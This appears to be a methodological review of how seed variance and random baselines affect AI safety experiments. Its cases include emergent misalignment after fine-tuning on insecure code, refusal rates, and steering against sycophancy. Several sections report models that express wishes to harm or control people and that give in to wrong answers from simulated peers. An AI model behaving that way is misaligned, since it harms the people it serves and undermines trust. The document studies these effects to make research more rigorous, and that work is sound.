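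*Not Just RLHF* (2026) belongs in the second row, although its appendix has the heading "Multi-seed variance". The paper tests how often a model accepts a wrong answer when several simulated peers all give it. The model accepted it on 75.75, 78.00 and 79.50 per cent of 400 questions under three seeds, but those seeds only chose which wrong answer the peers would give. The standard deviation of 1.9 points is small compared with the gaps of 15 and 30 points between the paper's main conditions, so the choice of wrong answer hardly matters. A retrained copy of the model might still give in far more or less often. A reader could easily mistake "three seeds, ±2 points" for a training result, so a registration should state what each seed controls.

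### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Fraser and colleagues compared the effects of sampling seeds and fine-tuning seeds. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general instruction datasets, including versions without safety-related questions. They trained each combination with five seeds for five epochs (passes through the data). They tested every model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word, and at 0.7, where its answers vary. Differences between copies of a model at temperature 0 therefore come from training, while differences at 0.7 come from both training and sampling.

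The range of 0.73 to 0.82 comes from the Llama model after four epochs on one of the datasets, at temperature 0.7. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of nine points corresponds to a standard deviation of about four, close to the safety team's 3.6. But this range is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so a team that used it for planning would probably overestimate its own spread.

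The main finding did not depend on the seed: in every combination, fine-tuning on harmless data made the models substantially more harmful than the base model. A smaller finding, that Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, was less certain because the ranges across seeds overlapped. Fraser and colleagues warn that a team with one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite. That risk may be smaller than the overlap suggests, because they tested the same models at both temperatures, and comparing each model with itself would remove most of the variation between seeds.

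They ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than one run each of five models. Extra runs of a small model can be cheap. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on one of their datasets cost $17.42 per run in 2025, so five runs would have cost less than $90.

*DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, shows that a few runs can be enough to detect a large effect. The researchers trained their method and a rival one, MAGIC, from three seeds each on one 7-billion-parameter model. The margins on the core safety measures were 10 to 100 times the spread across seeds. Differences in how the models handled harmless requests and followed instructions were much smaller, and the researchers treat them as noise. The spread among the MAGIC runs mixes the effect of the seed with differences in set-up, because one of the three is the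 published model and the other two are the team's own attempts to reproduce it. The main results also cover two other models, which the team trained only once.

### A noise floor of 7.7 points

Benchmark scores often come with an error bar based on the number of questions. On Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning test, which is not a safety benchmark, the error bar was ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions, but their three runs of one recipe differed by up to 7.7 points. All three models answered the same questions at temperature 0, so sampling did not contribute to the difference. If ±3.4 is a 95 per cent margin, as such figures usually are, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the spread across seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large.

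With only three runs, the true spread could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the low end exceeds 1.7, so the finding that training varied more than sampling is fairly safe if the scores are roughly normal. They may not be, because the run that scored 68.7 looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. It lost about 20 points on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested form 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the other two runs.

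The typical length of the models' reasoning, like its language, hardly depended on the seed, staying between 132 and 152 words. How much a measure varies between seeds matters when choosing the primary outcome. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest accuracy effect with 90 per cent power, and about 40 to detect one half that size, but they didn't have the resources for either. The repeated runs also invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They advise other teams to measure the noise before comparing recipes.

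### Emergent misalignment on twelve open models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm or control people when answering unrelated questions. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour far outside it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

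They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted the effect as present for a seed if the model trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the one trained on secure code, and as consistent if it was present for both seeds.

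| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
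| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither |

The paper's summary table counts seven further models without the effect, but its text counts six. The difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which, according to the appendix, has no alignment result for the second seed. The headline figure of "2 of 12" therefore includes a model that could not have met the criterion. Of the 11 models with alignment results for both seeds, two showed the effect twice, three showed it once and six never did.

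The p-values imply that the test was much weaker for some models than the design suggests. With 240 sentences and three completions each, every comparison should have 720 scores per side, so the standard error of the gap could be at most 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 10. But a gap of 1.34 with p = 0.205 implies a standard error of about 1, which is possible only if one side had 50 usable scores or fewer. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded some completions that involved code, which may be the reason.

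### Why "significant on both seeds" is a poor test of stability

Suppose insecure code causes misalignment in a model, and an experiment tests for this with two seeds, each test having 80 per cent power. Both tests will succeed 64 per cent of the time, exactly one will succeed 32 per cent of the time, and neither will succeed 4 per cent of the time. An effect that is the same in every run will therefore look "inconsistent" in about a third of such experiments. At 50 per cent power, exactly one success is the most likely result. For a rule that requires both tests to succeed to have 80 per cent power, each test would need about 89 per cent power.

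A mixed result, in which only one of the two tests finds a significant increase, is better evidence for the effect than against it. It would occur about 5 per cent of the time if insecure code had no effect, and 32 per cent of the time if the effect existed and each test had 80 per cent power. The 5 per cent figure is too low if runs vary, because Schreiber and Goldstein tested individual scores instead of runs.

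Comparing the two seeds with each other tests whether an effect is unstable. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the two gaps differ by 0.95 points, well under one standard error of the difference. The other two mixed results differ by roughly 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, if both seeds' estimates are about equally precise. None of the three differences is significant, and Llama-3.1-70B missed the "consistent" category because its p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff. The strongest evidence of real variation between runs comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper lists as unaffected. Its gap changed direction, and the two values are about 2.8 standard errors apart. Because this case was picked out from 11 models, it is suggestive at most.

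Treating each run as the unit of analysis is stricter still. Two seeds leave one degree of freedom, which raises the threshold for t to 12.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 reaches 5.5 and Qwen3-235B reaches 11.7, so neither of the two "consistent" models would pass. But the study has two runs for each of 11 models, which can be pooled if the seed spread is the same in all of them. The pooled estimate of the spread would be about 0.53 points, and an average gap of more than about 0.83 would be significant. Four models would then show emergent misalignment, including two of the three with mixed results. The assumption of equal spread is doubtful, because the two seeds differed by as little as 0.04 points in one model and as much as 1.36 in another. The same data can yield none, two or four affected models, depending on a rule that the researchers could have fixed beforehand.

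Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training before misalignment appears, but when to stop also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant gap was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. The models had learned 97 and 75 per cent of the coding task by then. A developer who took the stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second too late. Even these checkpoints may not be safe, because a weak test can miss a real gap.

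### Many datasets, few seeds

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) obtained a much more uniform result with three seeds in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every one of these datasets produced misalignment, and the matching datasets of correct answers did not. The repetition across fields is stronger evidence than the three seeds, because it shows that the effect does not depend on one set of examples. However, all the datasets were generated in a similar way, and these runs used only one model.

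The paper's secondary finding, that subtly wrong advice caused more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, is less certain. The difference is small, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues classified as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Repeating a run with new seeds on the same data would not reveal whether the result depends on that data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. At first, a few well-behaved examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models could again be pushed back and forth between misaligned and well-behaved states. Every run on the original data would have shared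 that flaw, whatever its seed. This example is consistent with the finding by Bouthillier and colleagues that the data sample matters more than the initial weights.

### New fine-tuning seeds and new pretraining seeds

Nearly all these safety experiments start from one finished base model, so they leave out the randomness of pretraining. Chang and colleagues included it by training three base models from different seeds on each of 25 pretraining datasets, then giving every base model the same safety training twice. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Each model answered 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times, giving a refusal rate for every prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of refusals across prompts. The correlations below are corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

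| What the two models share | Correlation of refusal patterns |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the base model nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed lowers the correlation in refusals by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. It also held with different safety data, though this was tested on only one pretraining dataset. A team that changed only the safety-training seed would therefore wrongly conclude that refusals hardly depend on chance.

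Chang and colleagues retrained models from one pretraining seed and found that they correlated at 0.844, only slightly higher than models from different seeds. They also trained models that shared only their initial weights or only their data order, and neither detectably increased the correlation. Another team would therefore need the base model itself, not just its pretraining seed, to reproduce its behaviour.

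The results for the average refusal rate differ from those for the pattern. The pretraining data accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in the average, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent, all with wide intervals. Estimating a pretraining dataset's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation between datasets (3.5 points). Comparing two datasets using one model each gave the wrong order 23 per cent of the time.

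A paper could truthfully report "three seeds" whether it used three base models or three safety-training seeds on one base model. Using three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points. If the variance shares are right, three safety-training seeds on one base model would reduce it only to about 3.0 points, and even an unlimited number of such seeds would leave it at about 2.7, because every run would share the random error from that base model.

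Running more seeds would not correct a faulty judge. The automatic judge in this study missed many refusals, so it put the average rate of non-refusal at 53 per cent, which an audit against human labels lowered to 28 per cent. This 25-point error is many times larger than the variation between models. It does not explain the main result, that models sharing a base model agree more closely, because human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern.

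These models are small and all come from one family of pretraining runs, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. Repeating the experiment at scale would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models at about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Most safety teams will have to use either one base model or a public collection with several pretraining seeds.

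Using only one base model matters less for a comparison between two fine-tuning recipes than these numbers suggest. Both of the safety team's arms start from the same model, so if that model is unusually compliant, both averages rise and the effect mostly cancels out of the difference between them. The remedy could still work better on one base model than on another, and running more fine-tuning seeds would not reveal this. The team can either add a second base model or explicitly limit its registered claim to the first, by name.

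## Control experiments: what random baselines score and how much they vary

Researchers often draw a random baseline only once, although its score can vary a lot between draws. They also use "random" for several different comparisons, and a method can pass one easily and fail another.

### Which explanation each baseline can exclude

| Baseline | What it holds constant | What it removes | Rival explanation it can exclude |
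|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or always giving the commonest answer | The test questions and the scoring | All information about the question | The answer format alone produces the score |
| Random direction in the model's activations | The model, the layer and the size of the push | The direction's link to the concept | Any push of that size would change the behaviour |
| Randomly chosen components | The number of components disabled and their layers | The method that picked them | Disabling any components in those layers would do the same damage |
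| Untrained network | The architecture, the data and the classifier that reads the network | Everything the network learned | The architecture and the classifier produce the score by themselves |
| Shuffled labels | The inputs, the frequency of each label and the fitting procedure | The link between an input and its label | The procedure finds a pattern in any data |
| Frozen control | The model, the test and the scoring software | The training | Noise or drift in the evaluation produces the change |

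A team can calculate the average score for random guessing, which is 25 per cent on questions with four equally likely options. The other baselines have to be run, and each can give a different result every time. The distribution of results over many runs is the *null distribution*, and a single run gives one point from it.

Refitting a classifier to shuffled labels is most useful when it has many parameters relative to the number of examples. A linear classifier that reads 5,000 activation values can usually fit any labelling of 200 examples perfectly, including a shuffled one, so its accuracy on those examples doesn't show that the activations encode the real labels.

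### A model that gained problems without training

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied whether a language model can improve by training on its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds on mathematics problems. In one method, STaR, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. In another, it wrote eight solutions per problem and trained on the ones that agreed with the majority, so it needed no answer key. For comparison, they also trained it on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation. They evaluated a frozen copy of the original model in the same way.

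The experiment was meant to show which individual problems a model gains and which it loses, since average accuracy can rise while a model forgets things it once could do. The frozen model first answered the same 200 problems twice, giving one answer per problem each time at temperature 0. It "lost" nine problems and "gained" six. In a trained model, that ratio of 1.5 losses per gain would look like evidence that training destroys more than it adds.

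Even at temperature 0, a model's answers can change between runs because servers process requests in batches. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4 out of 200. Taking 128 answers per problem and recording the share that were correct worked better. On this measure, the frozen model lost one problem and gained none.

Another statistic, the *expansion rate*, was unreliable even with many answers per problem. Researchers use it to judge whether training has given a model new abilities. Among problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts, it is the share that the trained model solves at least once in 128. The frozen model, whose weights never changed, solved seven of 25 such problems, a rate of 28 per cent.

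Each of the seven gains was a single correct answer in 128. If a model solves a problem once in every 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 per cent chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. When both happen, the problem counts as newly solved, although the model's ability hasn't changed. Models trained by majority vote scored 36, 17 and 19 per cent under three seeds, which is within the range for a model that never trained. Models trained by distillation scored 55 to 67 per cent, clearly above that range.

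The obvious fix is to require two correct answers instead of one. In a single comparison, this reduced the frozen model's rate to zero. But Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model at the start of every trained arm, which gave them 11 evaluations on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems. Comparing every pair in both orders gave 110 frozen comparisons. Their average rate was 5.8 per cent, with an interval of 3.8 to 7.8, and the highest was 13.6 per cent. One majority-vote model had scored 4.8 per cent, which looks like a small gain over a null of zero but no gain over 5.8.

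Xu and colleagues then stopped using thresholds. They pooled the 11 evaluations into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested each problem separately, correcting for the number of tests. To check the method, they held out each baseline evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model. The method produced no false detections in 11 tries, but with so few tries, the true false-detection rate could still be as high as 24 per cent of evaluations.

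With this test, distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had rarely or never solved, and the self-training methods improved results on at most two. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, distillation led five to two across all seeds, which is not significant. The experiment therefore supports a claim about rarely solved problems but does not show whether either method teaches a model to solve new ones.

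### How many times to repeat the baseline

Xu and colleagues recalculated the two-answer null from every possible subset of their 11 baseline evaluations to find out how many they had needed. With subsets of four, it ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent. With subsets of nine, it stayed within two percentage points of the value from all 11. They conclude that four evaluations are too few and that the estimate becomes trustworthy at nine.

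Nine evaluations is probably an optimistic estimate, because any nine of the 11 share most of their data with the full set and could hardly give a very different answer. The 110 comparisons also reuse the same 11 evaluations, so they carry much less information than 110 independent ones would. The estimate applies only to one statistic on one set of 60 problems. On a different benchmark, the same two-answer rule had a null of 12.8 per cent.

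Repeating a frozen control takes little compute because it requires no training. For the safety team, nine evaluations of the original model would mean answering 3,960 requests. The control should have as many evaluations as the trained arms, because a model tested more often has more chances to change state. On a set of 1,163 problems, Xu and colleagues found that the usual before-and-after control lost five. With four evaluations, the same number as the trained arms, it lost a median of eight. This made little difference to their conclusion, because STaR had lost 106 problems and majority voting 88.

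A frozen control can't reveal an artefact that only training triggers. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the distilled model picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent. Cut-off answers counted as wrong, so the most effective method appeared to be the most destructive. The frozen control did not show this problem because its style never changed. The researchers found it because they had logged answer length at every checkpoint.

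### Training seeds and a false fall in refusals

Repeating frozen controls also doesn't measure the randomness of training. When Xu and colleagues trained with three seeds, majority voting gave 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 losses per gain, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. STaR varied less, with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 losses per gain and accuracy gains of 5.6 to 6.9 points. Majority voting looked less destructive than STaR on the first seed but more destructive on the other two.

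Pooling the individual problems from the two later seeds gives p = 0.0076 in favour of STaR. Xu and colleagues do not rely on this figure because it ignores the variation between seeds. A Welch's test on the logarithms of the six ratios, which counts each run as one observation, gives p of about 0.24. They conclude only that the design of the majority-vote method does not determine its outcome. On AIME, all three seeds of a reinforcement-learning version of the method collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates.

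In the same study, Xu and colleagues tested whether self-training had weakened the model's refusals. On ten prompts, the score fell by ten points, the equivalent of one prompt, but the fall disappeared when they used 50 prompts. Three replicates of the refusal test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the −11.5-point change was statistically significant on its own. They therefore claim only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, which still allows for a loss that would matter in practice.

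The larger refusal test cost $2, while the additional training seeds cost $282. Registering the number of prompts in advance would have prevented this error at almost no cost.

### One random draw at 36 per cent, eight more averaging 8

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares disabling chosen attention heads, the model components that move information between positions in a text, with disabling random ones. The task is to continue a repeated pattern. After "A B" and later another "A", the model should predict "B". In one test on the model Pythia 1B, disabling the 11 heads that the method picked out reduced accuracy from 4.05 per cent to zero.

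In the first random control for this test, disabling random heads unexpectedly raised accuracy to 36.05 per cent, about nine times the intact model's. A check with eight more draws covered three models.

| Model | Accuracy with nothing disabled | Original random draw | Mean of eight further draws | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65% and 28.30% |
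| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75% and 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85% and 15.60% |

In OLMo 1B, the original random draw had the median score of the nine draws, so it would have served well as the only control. In Pythia 1B, it scored higher than the other eight. Disabling the chosen heads in Pythia 1B leaves accuracy at zero. That is 36 points below the original draw, eight points below the average of the new draws, and less than one point below the lowest. Three follow-up experiments failed to explain why some random sets raise accuracy so much.

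For Pythia 1B, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and accuracy can't fall below zero, so the draws must be heavily skewed. A team should list every draw in such a case, because the range "8.02 ± 8.20" includes negative accuracies and doesn't show the draw of 28.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* recommends at least five draws when the random control has a large or unexpected effect, and accepts one draw when the effect is small. A team therefore has to see the result before it knows which rule applies. If the original Pythia draw had been near 4 per cent, nobody would have had a reason to draw again, and the wide spread would have gone unnoticed. A team can avoid this by registering the number of draws for every condition in advance.

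Even one random draw can be informative, though. In another test, disabling the four heads selected by the method in OLMoE removed all 4.8 points of accuracy, but disabling four random heads in the same layers removed 3.5. Without this control, the whole drop would have seemed specific to the selected heads.

### Random directions in steering experiments

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers add a direction, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal state at one layer while it generates text. They usually build the direction by taking pairs of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and averaging the differences between the model's activations on them. If behaviour changes, the direction may represent the intended concept, or adding any direction may have a similar effect.

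Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They compared it with 960 random directions from three families:

- *Isotropic* directions can point anywhere in the model's activation space.
- *PCA-subspace* directions stay within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most.
- *Sign-randomized* directions use the same pairs of examples as the real one, but a coin toss decides which way round to subtract each pair. This is a form of label shuffling.

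Pushing a model equally far along different directions can disturb it to very different degrees. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. At its adjusted strength, the real direction shifted the model's preference between answers by 4.23 units. In the table, a cosine of 1 means that a random direction points the same way as the real one, and 0 means that it is perpendicular.

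| Family (320 draws each) | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the real direction | Draws with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| PCA subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The isotropic random directions moved the outcome the same way as the real direction, by 26.5 per cent as much on average, and one in 20 had more than half its effect. A team that compared steering only with no steering would attribute the real direction's whole effect to the concept, including the part that random directions also produce.

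The isotropic family is still the easiest to beat. In a space of about 5,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to the real one, so this family tests only unrelated directions. Across all 960 draws, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real direction had 73 per cent of the full effect. Beating isotropic directions therefore doesn't show that the real direction is the right one, or even close to it.

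Sign-randomized directions have the opposite problem, because many of them nearly reproduce the real direction or its reverse. If most of the paired differences lie along one line, flipping some of them leaves a sum that still lies largely on that line. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. For this direction A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation 0.58. More pairs would not help, because the part along u and the total length shrink at the same rate. All four draws that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.80 with it, so losing to them is weak evidence that the real direction is wrong.

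The registered criterion required the real direction's average effect to beat every family at a threshold of 1 per cent, after correction for three comparisons. The direction missed that threshold against the sign-randomized family, with p = 0.016, but would have passed at 5 per cent. The criterion also required an effect on the items where steering worked least well, and the direction failed that part against all three families. Luo and colleagues had not measured the power of this second test and treat its failure as inconclusive.

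Few steering studies can match 320 draws per family. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used five random directions of the same length as the real one and subtracted their average effect. If the draws are independent, averaging five reduces the noise in the baseline to about 45 per cent of a single draw's. But the paper's intervals were computed by resampling the test situations with the same five directions, so they leave out the uncertainty from drawing only those five.

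The main finding of one steering study is that a direction can beat random directions without following the intended meaning. The researchers built a direction to push models towards judging an action "expected" rather than "taboo" or "normal", with the three labels attached to the letters A, B and C. It easily beat the random baseline, with an adjusted effect of 4.63. When they attached the labels to different letters and applied the same kind of direction, the effect still followed the original letters, at 3.00 to 4.13, while the effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The steering had mostly made the models prefer a letter, which testing more random directions would not have revealed. On a different dataset of moral judgements, the steering did follow the meaning.

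Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used a single random direction as a control. They steered OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, as it wrote stories, trying to change the proportion of events that alter relationships between characters. At the second-highest strength, steering one way raised the proportion by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. At the highest strength, the changes were +26 and −33. The random direction, chosen to be perpendicular to the real one, also lowered the proportion at both strengths.

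One random direction is too few to show whether that fall is typical. The steered stories suggest it may be, because steering one way lowered the rate more than steering the other way raised it. Averaging the two changes at each strength leaves a fall of three to four points, as would happen if any strong push made such events somewhat rarer. The steering effects are several times larger and change sign with the direction, so a general effect of strong pushes probably doesn't explain them. A steering effect of five points would have been impossible to interpret without more random directions.

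### Untrained networks that match trained ones

Researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, they conclude that the network has learned to represent that property. They can test this conclusion by training a probe on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture. Random weights transform the input but can preserve the information in it, so a probe can sometimes recover the property from a network that has learned nothing.

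In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared six models pretrained on recordings of brain activity with untrained copies. On two tasks, recognising sleep stages and emotions, the untrained copies matched or beat half of the pretrained models. These are not language models, so the proportion may be quite different for a probe for detecting deception in a chatbot, but the same comparison would be just as easy to run there.

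An untrained copy of a model is also a baseline for fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained and untrained versions of each model on five benchmarks, with five seeds per combination. Pretraining improved the score by more than twice the spread across seeds in only five of 30 cases. In one case it clearly hurt, lowering the score by 0.29 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

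The researchers used a separate learning rate for the untrained baseline, because an untrained network usually needs a higher one. Using the pretrained model's rate for both would have left the baseline undertrained and exaggerated the benefit of pretraining. They also chose which layer to probe without looking at the test scores. Choosing the layer with the best test score would have raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, which would put any baseline without the same choice of layers at a disadvantage.

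### Why an easy baseline lets almost any method pass

Some baselines score so low and vary so little that any method that uses the input will beat them. For example, in Jeon and colleagues' results on imagined movement, a task with four options, guessing scores 25 per cent and the best fine-tuned model scored 35. A paper that compared the model only with guessing could have reported a ten-point success, but a simple classifier that used only signal strength in five frequency bands scored 48 to 49.

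The story experiment shows the same thing on a longer scale. Before steering anything, Jung and colleagues trained probes to predict what kinds of event would come later in a story. In all four models, the probes did significantly better than a baseline that always predicted each type's usual frequency, for at least the next four events. Compared with classifiers that read only the text so far, they had a reliable advantage only for the next event. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second tests whether the model's internal state makes information available that the text doesn't.

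In high-dimensional spaces, a result can exceed a random baseline by a large factor because the baseline is close to zero. To find the internal structure behind emergent misalignment, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a small set of directions for a "reckless" persona in each of four subject areas. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would. Random sets of four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions overlap by only 0.08 per cent, so nearly any real structure will exceed that hundreds of times over. Directions for writing style, extracted the same way, overlapped even more, at about a thousand times the random level. Nadaf therefore used a harder test, which measured how much of the persona structure lies within the style directions, and found that about 82 per cent lies outside them.

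The same paper measures how closely the first step of fine-tuning points towards misaligned answers. For training on insecure code, the cosine was 0.0192, more than 6,000 times that of a random direction. But it was higher still for training on harmless chat (0.0233) and on insecure code with the link between requests and answers destroyed (0.0316), so comparing insecure code only with a random direction would have produced a dramatic but meaningless result. Insecure code pointed further towards misalignment than the same code presented as teaching material, but only by about 7 per cent of their shared level, and the difference appeared in 69 per cent of prompt groups.

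In Nadaf's strongest result, removing the persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero over three seeds, while removing random directions changed nothing. The effect is large, but the control is again easy to beat, because a few random directions out of 5,120 contain very little of what the model is computing. Removing directions that the model uses heavily, such as those for style, would be a stricter test. Removing the persona directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have blocked learning more generally.

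Extra seeds and stricter significance thresholds make a team more certain that its method beats the baseline, but they don't make an easy baseline harder to beat. The hypothetical safety team plans to register 500 ordinary examples as its baseline, which rules out extra training as the cause of an improvement. If the team also wants to claim that its careful selection of safety examples matters, it needs to register another arm that trains on 500 safety examples drawn at random from the uncurated pool. The gap between the curated and random arms will probably be smaller than four points, and the team will need more runs to detect it.

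## How baseline spread sets the threshold for accepting a result

Once a team has chosen its baseline, it has to decide how far from that baseline a result must lie to count. A common rule is to run the baseline a few times and accept a treated result that lies more than two standard deviations above the baseline mean. The rule comes from the normal distribution, in which only 2.3 per cent of values lie that far above the mean. But it has this error rate only if the team knows the true mean and standard deviation, and a handful of baseline runs gives rough estimates of both.

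### The false-positive rate of the two-standard-deviation rule

Suppose the treatment does nothing, so a treated run is just one more draw from the baseline distribution. If the true seed spread is σ, the treated run has a variance of σ² and the mean of m baseline runs has a variance of σ²/m. The gap between them therefore has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/m). The team doesn't know σ, so it uses s, the standard deviation of its m baseline runs. If scores are normally distributed,

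t = (treated run − baseline mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/m))

follows a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With three baseline runs, a gap of 2s gives t = 2 / √(4/3), or 1.73. With two degrees of freedom, t exceeds 1.73 by chance 11.3 per cent of the time, about five times as often as the rule promises.

Most of the excess error comes from estimating the spread, σ. If the team knew σ and had to estimate only the mean, three baseline runs would give an error rate of 4.2 per cent.

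To fix the error rate, the team solves the same formula for the threshold:

threshold = baseline mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

Here t is the one-sided critical value with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The last two columns of the table give the required distance from the baseline mean as a multiple of s.

| Baseline runs | False positives under the two-standard-deviation rule | Distance needed for a 5% error rate | Distance needed for a 2.5% error rate |
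|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% | 7.73 | 15.56 |
| 3 | 11.3% | 3.37 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 2.34 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1.92 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 1.77 | 2.14 |
| Mean and spread known | 2.3% | 1.64 | 1.96 |

From nine baseline runs onwards, the two-standard-deviation rule keeps false positives below 5 per cent. With fewer, the team needs the corrected threshold.

Some programs, including Python's NumPy library by default, divide by m instead of m − 1 when they calculate a standard deviation. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) points out that with three runs, the correct value, which uses m − 1, is 1.22 times as large. Using the smaller value in the two-standard-deviation rule would raise the false-positive rate from 11 to nearly 15 per cent.

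Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people, and they use the same formula, which they call the Crawford–Howell test. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who experiences tastes when hearing words, explains that they use it because treating the standard deviation of fewer than 50 controls as the population's makes the individual look more unusual than he or she is.

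### Averages of several treated runs

If the team has n treated runs, their mean varies less than a single run, and the threshold becomes

baseline mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

The safety team wants low scores, so it subtracts the margin from the baseline mean instead of adding it. Its three baseline runs have a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 3.6. At a 5 per cent error rate, the mean of three treated runs would have to fall below 78 − 2.92 × 3.6 × √(2/3), or 69.4. If the team uses both arms to estimate the spread, it has four degrees of freedom instead of two, and the threshold rises to 71.7. The observed mean of 74 is too high to meet either threshold.

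Published rules for accepting a result often don't account for the number of runs. In the paper on fluid interfaces, a difference between two configurations counts as significant if it exceeds twice their pooled standard deviation. With three seeds each, identical configurations would pass this test about 7 per cent of the time. With ten seeds each, they would pass about three times in 10,000, because the averages become more precise while the threshold stays the same. The rule would also usually reject a real difference of 1.5 standard deviations, however many seeds were added. It is therefore better suited to setting the smallest difference that matters than to testing whether a difference arose by chance.

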